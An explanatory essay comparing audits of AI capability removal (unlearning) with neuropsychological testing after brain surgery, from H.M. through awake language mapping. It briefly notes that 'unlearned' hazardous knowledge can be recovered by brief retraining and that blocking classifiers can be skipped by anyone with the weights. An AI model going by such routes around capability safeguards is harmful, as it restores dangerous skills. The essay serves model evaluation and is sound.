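# Auditing Collateral Damage After Targeted Capability Removal: Lessons from Brain Surgery Assessment

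## Targeted removal, and how averages hide narrow damage

Targeted removal is any change to a trained AI model meant to delete one body of knowledge or one ability and nothing else. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to lose what it knows about enhancing viruses but still answer questions about vaccines. Even when the removal succeeds, the model may also lose knowledge, ability or good conduct that the developer meant to keep. This unintended loss is collateral damage. Developers can easily miss it if they check the altered model mainly by its average scores, because an average barely moves when one small thing breaks. Neurosurgeons who remove part of a brain face a comparable problem, and they have long experience of testing for what the patient lost in the operation.

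### What a removal changes

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually until the predictions become good. A large model has billions of them. Each fact is spread across many weights, and the weights that hold a model's knowledge of virology are also used for chemistry and English grammar. A change large enough to disturb one piece of knowledge will therefore often disturb others.

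Developers have several reasons to try it anyway. A model may have memorized a private person's address, and European data protection law gives people a right, in many circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Copyright holders object when a model can reproduce their books. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible, or write code that breaks into a computer, is also dangerous whenever someone gets past its refusals.

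Alternatively, developers can train the model to refuse or run a separate program that blocks certain requests. Both leave the knowledge in the weights, so a clever prompt may still bring it out, and anyone who can download the weights can skip the blocking program. The cleanest remedy would be to train a new model from scratch without the unwanted material. Researchers do this with small models to get a retrained reference, which shows what a clean removal would leave, but for a large commercial model it would mean paying for the whole training run again. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that makes a model lose specified knowledge through further training or direct changes to its weights.

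Most unlearning methods need two sets of examples. The forget set contains material the model should unlearn, such as papers on virus enhancement. The retain set, often ordinary encyclopedia or web text, protects what the model should keep. Training uses both sets at once, usually by minimizing a sum of two terms. One term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the other falls as it gets better on the retain set. The developer weights the two terms to choose how much damage to accept in exchange for a more thorough removal.

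This arrangement is weakest at protecting adjacent knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge that shares words, concepts or internal representations with the forget set. For example, a retain set of general web text may contain almost nothing about vaccine manufacture, so nothing in the training objective protects that knowledge.

Gradient ascent, one of a few families of removal methods, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less probable on forget-set text. It has no natural stopping point because the model's error can grow without limit, and running it too long destroys the model's ability to write at all.

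Negative preference optimization was a response to that instability. It weakens each push as the unwanted answer becomes less probable than it was in the original model. It does this by multiplying the gradient-ascent push by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability and β is a setting the developer picks. At the start, r and the multiplier both equal 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β set to 1, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as probable as it was originally.

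Activation perturbation targets a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The developer picks a layer and trains the weights so that forget-set text produces scrambled activations there, often by pulling them toward a fixed random direction. The training also keeps the activations for retain-set text nearly the same as before.

Direct weight edits mostly don't use a training loop. In a model edit, the developer identifies the part of the network that carries a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and calculates a small change to those weights that alters the model's answer. These edits usually target one or a few facts, though some researchers also disable whole components that respond to unwanted material.

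None of these methods guarantees that the knowledge is gone rather than just hard to reach, and researchers have often recovered "unlearned" material with brief further training. This failure is separate from collateral damage, but both can occur in the same model, leaving the hazardous knowledge recoverable and something useful lost.

### The arithmetic of dilution

After removing a capability, the developer needs to know what else changed. Developers use perplexity and benchmark accuracy for much of this check. Both are aggregate metrics, which average results over many kinds of test item into one score.

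Perplexity is e raised to the model's average loss per token on a test text, and lower is better. At each position in the text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 5 nats to about 0.7%. An average loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of e², or about 7.39, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

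Suppose one subject makes up 0.1% of the test tokens, and a removal raises the model's loss on that subject from 2 nats to 5 while the loss on everything else stays at 2. Perplexity on the subject rises from 7.39 to about 148, which is severe damage. But the overall mean loss rises only to 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 5, or 2.003, and overall perplexity rises only from about 7.39 to 7.41.

The rise in mean loss is the subject's share of the tokens multiplied by the rise in loss on that subject, so the mean can hide severe damage when the share is small. In a more extreme case, the model forgets the subject so completely that it guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Its loss on the subject is then about 11.5 nats, but overall perplexity rises by less than 1%, to 7.46.

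Benchmark accuracy, the share of questions on a standard test that the model answers correctly, dilutes damage in the same way. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a widely used test, covers 57 subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, so pure guessing scores about 25%. If a removal takes one subject from 80% to 25%, the model does no better than guessing in that subject, but the average across all 57 subjects, weighted equally, drops by only 55/57 of a point, or about one point.

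The damage is even harder to see when evaluators count every question equally, as many do. The test has about 14,000 questions, with only 100 in the smallest subjects, so a 55-point fall in one of those subjects lowers the total score by about 0.4 points. For two scores near 80% on 14,000 questions, treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, so the drop can't be distinguished from noise. Within the subject, the standard error is about six points, so the same answers show a fall of about nine standard errors.

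Gains elsewhere can hide the loss completely. If this subject collapses while the other 56 equally weighted subjects each improve by one point, the average ends slightly higher than it began. This can happen when developers remove a capability while building a new commercial model, because the new model is supposed to be better at most things. An ability that no test item measures has a weight of zero, so losing it cannot change the score.

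Averages are still useful for catching broad damage, such as when a gradient-ascent run goes too far, and they are easy to compute. But they are poor at detecting the narrow damage that a targeted removal is most likely to cause.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, is a commercial example. A week earlier, the company had restricted access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it could do in cybersecurity. Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber skills than Mythos Preview and was to be the first model on which Anthropic tried new cyber safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the release announcement that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber skill more than everything else, which is the aim of a targeted removal. The case fits the definition only loosely because Anthropic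 did not say whether it used unlearning, changed the training data or did something else.

The fullest evidence on whether the reduction worked is in the company's system card, the long safety report that accompanies a release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an unofficial Chinese translation of that report, Opus 4.7 was about as skilled at cyber tasks as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scoring slightly higher on some tests and slightly lower on others. Anthropic had expected this, given its reduction efforts. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73%, against 74% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. In the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated corporate network, Opus 4.7 completed fewer steps than Opus 4.6.

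By contrast, Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on a test on the Firefox browser. It gained at least partial control in 45.2% of 250 trials, about twice the 22.8% of Opus 4.6, though it produced a full working exploit in only 1.2%. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, put Opus 4.7 at 35.2% on the Firefox test, ten points below the April figure. The gain should be interpreted cautiously because results on a single test can vary that much between reports.

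Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but its cyber scores were flat. A modest differential reduction would produce roughly this result, but so would new training that happened to add little cyber skill. Only a comparison with a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction could distinguish these explanations, and the published comparisons are with other models.

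The same gap makes side effects hard to judge. Neither the announcement nor the system card's chapter on cybersecurity mentions any side effect of the reduction. The obvious skills to check are adjacent ones that defenders and ordinary programmers need, such as tracing a memory error or explaining a security patch. A general improvement in coding could easily hide a small loss in those skills, and the cyber results don't show whether one occurred.

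The card does contain a clear case of dilution, in a part unrelated to cybersecurity. Across all its single-turn tests of harmful requests, Anthropic found that the share of harmless responses fell 1.3 points, from 99.27% for Opus 4.6 to 97.98% for Opus 4.7. Almost all of the drop came from one category, illegal and controlled substances. Opus 4.7 failed to respond appropriately to 22% of those requests, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6, typically by giving overly specific advice on safer drug use. The tests covered 16 broad areas. If each counted equally, a 17-point rise in one area's failure rate would lower the average by about 1.1 points, close to the actual drop.

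Anthropic also ran a harder set of requests that excluded illegal substances. On that set the two models scored 99.05% and 99.19%, a difference within the margin of error. Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that nothing had changed. Anthropic found the drug-advice problem because it had scored that category separately. It does not link the problem to the cyber reduction, and there is no particular reason to think the two are connected.

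Most of the practical restriction on Opus 4.7 came from outside the weights, through classifiers that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. Anthropic later reported that the model's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1% with the classifiers on. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi came to a similar view: "The action here is in the classifiers." This matters for collateral damage because a security professional blocked by the classifiers can apply for an exemption and get the full model back, but an exemption can't restore a skill that training has removed from the weights.

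Outsiders had little evidence to go on. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described speculation among users that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude, or deliberately scaled it back, to save money or free computing power for other projects. Anthropic denied that any changes it made were to redirect computing resources. Complaints like these have many possible causes and are not evidence of damage from the cyber reduction. But users can't tell from average scores whether a model has lost one narrow ability.

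The company described a different approach for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. SecurityWeek reported that the company had avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks, so there was less to remove afterwards. The model was nearly as good as Mythos 5, the company's most capable system, at spotting software vulnerabilities, but well behind it at turning them into working exploits. A single cyber score would have hidden the difference between those two results, which is most of what matters to a defender.

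### The surgical parallel

Surgeons face the same difficulty. Resection, the surgical removal of tissue, can take out a tumor or the source of a patient's seizures, and a wider resection often treats the disease more effectively. But the diseased tissue may border eloquent cortex, brain surface whose removal causes a clear loss of speech, movement or sensation. Its exact position varies between people, so surgeons often look for it with stimulation mapping, passing a small current into a site while the patient performs a task. Before the operation, a neuropsychologist also gives the patient a battery, a fixed set of tests that each measure one function and are reported separately. The patient might name pictures, recall a list of words and copy a complicated drawing. Some months after the operation, the patient takes the battery again, and the neuropsychologist compares each score with the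 earlier one. If picture naming has collapsed and the other abilities have held up, the naming score shows the loss clearly, while an average over the whole battery might fall by only a few points.

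## Patients with normal test scores and serious losses

Neuropsychologists test for specific losses partly because patients with serious deficits kept passing general examinations. Three histories explain much of what a modern test battery contains. In each, people had normal or even superior scores on the usual tests after brain surgery, and researchers could measure the loss only after designing a test for it.

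### H.M.

H.M. was a patient whose full name researchers kept private until he died in 2008. He wound coils for electric motors until epilepsy made work impossible. Heavy medication did not control his seizures, so on 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Scoville later called the operation "frankly experimental".

The removal reached about 8 cm back from the tips of the lobes. In *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, Scoville and Milner (1957) thought it had probably destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe, along with the amygdala and some nearby cortex. They could not check this without an autopsy. The loss seems to have been somewhat smaller. According to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, a much later study of H.M., roughly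 the rear half of the main body of the hippocampus survived, though nobody determined whether it still worked.

The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner, he could not remember having eaten. When Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953.

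His IQ was 112, up from 104 in August 1953, just before the operation. Scoville and Milner suggested that the score rose simply because he was less drowsy. On the Wechsler Memory Scale, a set of memory tests on which 100 is about average, he scored 67. He has no memory score from before the operation, so nobody can say how many points he lost. That hardly matters for a loss this large and sudden, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed without a baseline.

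The intelligence test did not detect the amnesia because its tasks draw on knowledge learned long ago or on material the person has just seen or heard, and H.M. could still use both. The tasks include defining words, repeating strings of digits, doing mental arithmetic and arranging colored blocks to match a pattern. H.M. and the two other patients with the worst memory loss could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but they forgot it as soon as their attention moved elsewhere. People taking an intelligence test are never asked to recall the earlier tasks, so forgetting them does not lower their scores.

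Scoville and Milner reported both scores for seven patients, all tested after surgery. The last column of the table is the simple mean of the two scores, which they did not calculate.

| Patient | Removal | Lasting memory loss | IQ | Memory score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 8 cm, both sides | Severe | 112 | 67 | 89.5 |
| D.C. | 5.5 cm, both sides | Severe | 122 | 70 | 96 |
| M.B. | 8 cm, both sides | Severe | 78 | 60 | 69 |
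| A.Z. | 5 cm, both sides | Moderate | 96 | 84 | 90 |
| M.R. | 5 cm, both sides | Moderate | 123 | 81 | 102 |
| I.S. | 4 cm, both sides, hippocampus spared | None | 122 | 125 | 123.5 |
| E.G. | 9 cm, right side only | None | 93 | 90 | 91.5 |

H.M. and E.G. have almost the same mean test score, although E.G. remembered normally and H.M. forgot each day as it passed. M.R. did not know what month it was, but her mean is slightly above 100.

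Even a memory test can miss this kind of loss if the examiner asks for recall too soon. A.Z. repeated a story normally when Milner asked for it immediately, but after hearing a second story, she could not recall the first without prompting. The sensitive test was delayed recall, in which the examiner gives the patient another activity and then asks for the original material again.

Scoville might have learned of the danger to memory before he operated on H.M. In December 1952, he had made an equally large removal in M.B., a woman with manic-depressive psychosis. Before surgery, she could remember the exact times of her clinic appointments. The operation left her with a memory loss like H.M.'s, but her disturbed emotional state hid it, and formal testing revealed it only in November 1953, more than two months after H.M.'s surgery. Another five psychiatric patients had smaller removals in 1951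 and 1952, and Milner found memory defects in all five when she examined them in 1955. Some of these patients were too ill for long testing, but a few minutes of delayed recall with the calmer ones could have revealed the problem. Nobody tested memory because nobody had thought it was at risk. Scoville and Milner called the result "totally unexpected" and published partly to warn other surgeons.

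H.M. is a standard example of a dissociation, a pattern in which one function is lost while another is spared. He failed at new learning but passed at reasoning. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation because the evidence runs in only one direction. I.S. is a useful comparison because she had surgery on the same part of the brain, with the hippocampus left in place, and remembered very well, which shows that surgery in that area does not always damage memory.

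A single dissociation can still mislead. If one test is harder than the other, any general weakening of the brain would show up on the harder test first. A dissociation also covers only the functions that somebody measured. Scoville and Milner's "extensive test battery" found no deficit in H.M.'s perception, abstract thinking or reasoning, but *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* attributes language deficits to him as well, though that claim is disputed.

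### Patients with a severed corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is the band of nerve fibers that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading from one side to the other. In the 1940s Andrew Akelaitis, a physician at the University of Rochester, gave a wide variety of tests to more than two dozen patients who had had such operations. He found no consistent deficit that he could attribute to the cut.

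Akelaitis (1941) also had a sensible explanation for the apathy, amnesia and personality changes that earlier doctors had reported. Those doctors had studied people with tumors, strokes and degenerative disease, which damage much else besides the callosum. His own patients had cleaner lesions and seemed well. *Interhemispheric relationships* (Sperry, Gazzaniga and Bogen, 1969) describes how his reports, together with similar findings in animals, led to two decades of general agreement that this enormous bundle of fibers apparently did very little.

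Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, began studying the puzzle in cats and monkeys. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* recounts that the animals also seemed normal at first after surgery. Sperry's group therefore cut the optic chiasm too, where some fibers from each eye cross to the opposite hemisphere. Each eye then supplied only the hemisphere on its own side. An animal that had learned a visual task with one eye covered did not know it when it had to use the other eye.

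In 1962 the group first looked for the same effect in a patient, a 48-year-old war veteran. Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry (1962) reported in *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* that early testing tended to support the animal findings.

Surgeons leave the optic chiasm alone in people, so the researchers had to control where an image fell instead. A typical test goes like this:

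1. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen.
2. A picture of a spoon appears to the left of the dot for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move toward it. Everything to the left of the point of gaze goes first to the right hemisphere, and with the callosum cut it stays there.
3. The researcher asks what the patient saw. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and it received no picture, so the patient reports seeing nothing.
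4. The patient reaches under the screen with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, and feels several hidden objects. The hand picks out the spoon.

Without the last step, the result could mean that the patient was blind on that side, inattentive, or confused about the task. A correct choice with the left hand rules these out, which leaves the explanation that the information did not reach the hemisphere that speaks.

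Tests of touch give the same result and don't require a screen. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested TJ, a patient with an average intelligence rating whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum nearly three years earlier. They blindfolded her and touched points on her fingers. She indicated the spot correctly with the thumb of the same hand 26 times out of 26, but she found the matching spot on the other hand only 4 times out of 30, where guessing would give 7 or 8. When she held an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, although that hand had just located every touch correctly.

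In an ordinary examination, a patient like TJ has many ways to compensate for the lack of an intact callosum. She can move her eyes so that both hemispheres see the whole room, and both hemispheres hear the examiner's questions and her own spoken answers. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists "social ordinariness" among the basic features of the condition, and adds that patients become better at sharing information between the hemispheres over the years. A test that allows these workarounds therefore mostly measures how well the patient compensates. Glickstein and Berlucchi (2008), in *Classical disconnection studies of the corpus callosum*, credit the discovery partly to experiments that restricted sensory input to one hemisphere.

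Akelaitis may also have found so little because some of his patients still had a working connection between the hemispheres. His series included partial as well as complete sections, and no scan at the time could confirm how much a surgeon had cut. Bekir and colleagues also tested BT, a man with only about 1 cm of callosum left at the back. They expected him to fail everything except the visual tasks, but he passed every test and matched touches across his hands 10 times out of 10. If such a small remnant can be enough, a few missed fibers could explain why some of Akelaitis's patients showed no deficits.

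This is an inference, as Bekir and colleagues do not discuss Akelaitis's cases. BT also had about six years to recover before they first tested him, whereas some earlier patients with a similar remnant did show selective deficits when tested within six months of surgery. Incomplete cuts can't easily explain the whole series either, since Akelaitis counted complete sections among his cases. Both explanations are probably partly right. Open routes would have hidden the deficit in patients whose callosum was completely cut, and patients with incomplete cuts may not have had one.

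Researchers still disagree about compensation. In recent years another research group has reported patients with complete sections who could respond to a stimulus on either side with either hand. Bekir and colleagues found the classical deficits in all three of their complete cases. They suspect that the other group's patients were cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up hints from something the other has made the body do. But some of their own evidence is weak. They counted a patient as failing whenever his score was not significantly above chance, so one man was counted as failing to name objects in his left hand even though he got 3 out of 5 right, where they put guessing at 20%. Five trials are too few to show whether he had lost the ability or it was only weakened.

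TJ's results also contain a small example of a double dissociation. Usually this means that one patient fails task A and passes task B, while a patient with different damage does the reverse. In TJ's case, the contrast was between her two hands. With her right hand she named 6 objects out of 6, but she could not arrange four colored blocks into a square, let alone copy a pattern with them. With her left hand she copied 5 patterns out of 6, but she could not name the one object she was given. If naming were just the harder task, both hands should have done worse at it. TJ attempted only two patterns with her right hand, so her case illustrates a double dissociation but does not prove one.

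Bell and Halligan (2009) credit the charting of dissociations with much of what neuropsychologists know about how the mind is organized. It is harder to tell whether a dissociation reveals separate parts of the mind, but someone checking for damage does not need to settle that. After a double dissociation between two tests, a good score on either one is no longer evidence that the patient would pass the other.

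### EVR and the errand tests

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant they called EVR. Surgeons had removed a tumor from beneath his frontal lobes, and the operation also destroyed cortex on the underside and lower inner surface of both lobes. Afterwards he lost one job after another and went bankrupt in a business venture. He could take hours to choose a restaurant because he compared each one's menu, seating and management.

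His measured intelligence was superior, and the rest of his neurological and neuropsychological examination was normal. People who saw these scores thought he was faking an illness. But the changes stayed the same for eight years, and scans showed damage confined to that region. Comparison patients with damage higher up or on the outer side of the frontal lobes did not have the same problems.

The evidence for EVR's loss was his biography, which is a poor measure. People without brain damage go bankrupt too, and a life history gives doctors no score to compare before and after an operation. Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, found a way to measure a similar loss. Their three patients had frontal injuries from accidents rather than surgery. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also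 did well on a variety of tests meant to detect frontal damage.

Shallice and Burgess gave the three patients two tests made up of fairly simple jobs that they had to organize for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes. In one, on a shopping street near a London hospital, the patients had errands to run, such as buying a brown loaf and finding the information they needed for a postcard, and rules to follow, such as spending as little as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time among six tasks. All three had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one job and neglected the rest.

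Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later unless something in front of them prompted them. In an ordinary test, the examiner always provides that prompt by setting one problem at a time, explaining the goal, saying when to start and moving on to the next item. The examiner thus does much of the organizing that the patient can no longer do himself. Nobody does this for him in daily life, so he can have trouble there despite an excellent score.

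Three patients are a small sample, but *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* reports that an easier form of the shopping task distinguished well between a wider group of neurological patients and healthy people, even after allowing for IQ. So a battery needs at least one long task that the patient has to organize alone. Such a task takes a long time to give, and the result reveals little about why someone failed. H.M. would probably have failed the errands too, because he would have forgotten what they were. Shallice and Burgess could rule out forgetting only because they had also given their patients narrower tests.

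## Mapping language before a brain tumor is removed

Milner's tests could only show a loss after it had happened. When a tumor lies near the brain's language areas, surgeons can test before they remove tissue. They wake the patient during the operation and use stimulation mapping. If the current at one site stops the patient from speaking or naming a familiar picture, the surgeons leave the tissue at that site in place.

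Most of these patients have a glioma, a tumor that starts in the brain's supporting cells and grows among healthy tissue without a clean edge. Patients tend to live longer when the surgeon removes more of the tumor, and some surgeons now deliberately cut past its visible edge into tissue that may still work. Surgeons can't safely rely on an anatomical atlas to locate language, partly because its location varies between people. Sanai, Mirzadeh and Berger (2008), in *Functional Outcome after Language Mapping for Glioma Resection*, also point out that a growing tumor distorts the brain around it and that working tissue can survive inside the tumor.

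### The operation

Testing begins before surgery. *Resection of Gliomas with and without Neuropsychological Support during Awake Craniotomy* (Kelm, Sollmann and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine at a Munich hospital. A neuropsychologist gives each patient a standard examination for aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, and tries out the tasks planned for the operating room, such as naming objects and counting.

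The team then drops items that the patient already fails, because the surgeon could otherwise mistake an error the patient would have made anyway for an effect of the electrical current. Chang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Intraoperative linguistic performance during awake brain surgery predicts postoperative linguistic deficits*, removed every picture that a patient had named wrongly or not at all. Rosengarth, Pai and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Language Paradigm for Intraoperative Language Mapping*, had patients practice each item beforehand and left out unfamiliar pictures.

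Repeating each test reduces the same risk. Sanai and colleagues stimulated every site three times. If the patient failed at least twice, they called the site positive, meaning that language seemed to depend on it. If a patient gets 5% of items wrong without stimulation and the errors are independent, the chance of two or more errors in three tries is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. At an error rate of 20%, the chance is about 10%. They tested about 13 sites per patient, so a 20% error rate would produce more than one false alarm in an average operation. Each false alarm could make the surgeon leave tumor behind unnecessarily.

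But poor language before surgery does not rule out mapping. Hartung, Huenges Wajer and colleagues (2025), in *Awake Craniotomy in Patients With Language Deficits*, reviewed 48 such patients. All could do some language task during the operation, and the team found sites or pathways important for language in 43.

On the day of surgery, the patient usually sleeps while the surgeon opens the skull. The anesthetist stops the sedation about ten minutes before testing. Local anesthetic numbs the scalp and the membrane around the brain, and the brain itself does not feel pain.

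The surgeon then finds the right strength of current. The probe typically has two tips 5 mm apart and delivers 50 or 60 pulses a second. In Chang and colleagues' procedure, the patient counts aloud and moves an arm while the surgeon raises the current, within a range of 2 to 10 milliamps, until the mouth twitches, a limb moves or speech falters. The surgeon uses that strength from then on. Sanai and colleagues started at 1.5 milliamps and never went above 6.

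Too much stimulation can cause a seizure, so surgeons usually limit each burst to about four seconds, and the patient has to complete a test item in that time. Sanai and colleagues also recorded the brain's electrical activity, because a seizure too small to see can also cause language errors. They kept an ice-cold salt solution ready to stop larger seizures.

For most of the mapping, the patient names line drawings while the surgeon moves the probe across the cortex (in 5 mm steps at the Munich hospital). The neuropsychologist watches for a wrong word, a missing word, slurred speech or a long delay, and tells the surgeon at once. Some errors come from stress, a lapse of concentration or the muscles. To rule out muscle effects, Sanai and colleagues counted a sudden silence as a speech arrest only if the mouth and throat did not move. The surgeon marks each positive site with a small numbered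 tag.

Judging these errors takes skill. Kelm and colleagues compared 47 operations in which a neuropsychologist gave the language tests with 14 in which the patient spoke another language and a bilingual doctor gave them instead. Surgeons removed the whole visible tumor in 62% of the first group and 29% of the second. But the second group also had larger tumors, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who gave the tests.

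After the map is finished, the patient keeps doing language tasks while the surgeon cuts. Chang and colleagues alternated picture naming with a test of meaning, in which the patient sees one picture and chooses which of two others goes with it. The surgeon stopped when errors appeared. Cutting below the surface can sever the fiber bundles that connect language areas, so Hartung and colleagues stimulated continuously at 1 to 2 milliamps as they went deeper.

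In *Real-Time Neuropsychological Testing Protocol for Left Temporal Brain Tumor Surgery*, Tomasino, Guarracino and colleagues (2021) cycled through a whole battery of tests during the resection. One patient, a 25-year-old man, named every picture correctly in the first four rounds. Over the first three, his score for repeating made-up words fell from 100% to 70%, and his score for telling speech sounds apart fell from 94% to 69%. A team that tested only naming would have missed this drop, though it was probably harmless, since he was getting tired and his results were almost entirely normal a week later.

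Errors near the end of the resection predict a patient's language over the next week better than over the next year. In 16 patients, Chang and colleagues found that scores in the operating room correlated with language scores a week later, at 0.68 for naming and 0.78 for the test of meaning. At three months, with only 10 patients left to test, they found no significant correlation.

### Evidence that mapping helps

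Surgeons need to know how close to a language site they can safely cut. *Cortical localization of temporal lobe language sites in patients with gliomas* (Haglund et al., 1994) studied 40 patients with tumors in the temporal lobe of the hemisphere that controls language. The distance from the edge of the resection to the nearest language site affected language after surgery more than the other factors studied, which included age, tumor size and the number of language sites. Significantly fewer patients had permanent deficits when this distance was more than 1 cm.

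These distances were not randomly assigned. A surgeon is more likely to cut close to a language site when the tumor itself reaches it, and such a tumor may damage language whatever the surgeon does. Still, Sanai and colleagues always kept a 1 cm margin around positive sites, while some other surgeons cut right up to them.

Sanai and colleagues also challenged an older rule that surgeons should open a large area of skull and keep searching until they found at least one positive site, partly to prove that the stimulation was working. In 250 consecutive patients, the team exposed only the tumor and up to 3 cm around it. They found no language site in 42% of patients and still operated.

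One week after surgery, 56 patients (22%) had new or worse language problems. By six months, only 4 of the 243 survivors (1.6%) still did. This is a good result, but a negative map did not guarantee that language would be spared. One of the 59 patients with no positive site in the exposed part of the frontal lobe had a permanent deficit, as did two of the 129 with none in the temporal lobe. Some of these patients may have had a positive site in another lobe. One case in 59 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

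The 1.6% figure covers only losses that a fairly simple examination could detect. At follow-up, doctors asked patients to count, name pictures, read single words, repeat sentences and write. They noted milder problems, such as occasionally saying the wrong word, but did not classify them as aphasia. *Glioma surgery with intraoperative mapping*, a Danish study that included mild deficits, cognitive problems and patients' own reports, found that 18% of patients had new or worse minor or moderate deficits a year after surgery. Only 10% had no deficit, compared with 39% before the operation.

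De Witt Hamer, Robles and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of intraoperative stimulation brain mapping on glioma surgery outcome*, compared surgery with and without mapping by pooling 90 published reports on about 8,000 patients. Severe, lasting deficits occurred in 3.4% of patients with mapping and 8.2% of those without. *Advances in Preoperative and Intraoperative Technologies for Safe Resection of Gliomas*, a 2025 review, gives a range of 8% to 29% for the rate without mapping, so it is clearer that deficits are less common with mapping than how much less common they are.

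The ASCO Post's *Neurologic and Survival Outcomes After Awake Craniotomy for Glioblastoma* describes a newer comparison called GLIOMAP, in patients with the most aggressive kind of glioma. Researchers matched 134 patients who had awake mapping with 402 similar patients who had surgery asleep. Six months later, 26% of the awake group had worsened on a standard neurological scale, compared with 41% of the asleep group. The awake group also had less tumor left, 1.9 ml on average compared with 5.9 ml, so removing less tumor can't explain their better function. But the researchers could match patients only on what hospitals had recorded. Surgeons choose awake surgery for people who can cooperate under stress, and those people might have done better anyway.

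Nowacka, Śniegocki and colleagues (2026), in *Awake Craniotomy Versus General Anesthesia for Resection of High-Grade Gliomas*, combined 11 studies with 2,689 patients. Only two of the studies had usable figures on deficits at three months. Their combined deficit rate was 13% after awake surgery and 21% after surgery under general anesthesia. GLIOMAP supplied nearly half the patients in that comparison, so the result does not independently support GLIOMAP's own findings. The one randomized trial among the 11 was small and favored general anesthesia. A larger trial, SAFE, is designed to randomly assign 246 patients to one method or the other. WhichTrial's *The SAFE-Trial* lists its expected completion as September 2026 but still shows it as recruiting.

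The evidence therefore favors mapping but does not settle how much it helps. A larger trial would also not change the fact that stimulation is an imperfect stand-in for removal, since it disturbs a site for a few seconds and a resection is permanent. *Mapping of the Language Cortex* notes that researchers have a limited understanding of how stimulation affects language, and that its effects may spread to distant areas. A site where stimulation disrupts language may be one that the brain could learn to do without. Conversely, if either of two sites can do the same job, disturbing each one alone may have no effect, but removing both would cause a loss.

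### Choosing the tasks

A negative result applies only to the task the patient was doing at the time. Hartung and colleagues are careful to call cortex "devoid of testable function" when they find nothing at 4 milliamps, their highest setting. *Distribution of Auditory and Visual Naming Sites* reports that in earlier studies, stimulation toward the front of the temporal lobe tended to stop patients from naming things they heard described, but not from naming pictures. A surgeon who tested only picture naming would have considered those sites safe to remove.

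The Dutch Linguistic Intraoperative Protocol (DuLIP) is an attempt to deal with this, using 17 tasks that cover the sounds, meanings and grammar of language. Collée, Vincent and colleagues (2023) explain in *Localization patterns of speech and language errors during awake brain surgery* that the tester chooses tasks based on where the tumor is. If it is near the supplementary motor area, which helps to start speech, the patient might complete unfinished sentences. If it is in the temporal lobe, the patient might name which of three pictures doesn't fit in meaning.

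Collée and colleagues checked this kind of matching against 930 errors that surgeons had reported in 102 articles. Speech arrests came mainly from the cortex that controls the mouth and the areas just in front of it. Errors of meaning came mostly from deeper sites, especially a long fiber bundle that links the front and back of the brain. The pattern supports choosing tasks by location, but the evidence is partly circular because a test can only reveal the errors it is designed to detect. Comprehension errors made up just 2.4% of the total, perhaps because few sites affect comprehension, or because most surgeons had only asked patients to name pictures.

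The choice of tasks also depends on the patient's life. *Language Assessment in Multilingualism and Awake Neurosurgery* recommends testing naming in each language a patient speaks, along with any other skill they rely on. A simultaneous interpreter, for example, might translate during the operation.

Every extra task takes time, and patients make more mistakes as they tire. The four-second limit also makes many abilities impossible to test. *Advances in Preoperative and Intraoperative Technologies for Safe Resection of Gliomas* lists memory encoding and abstract reasoning among the functions that are still hard to map, partly because there are no quick tests for them. The kind of planning that EVR lost would be even harder to map, since Shallice and Burgess needed at least 15 minutes to measure it.

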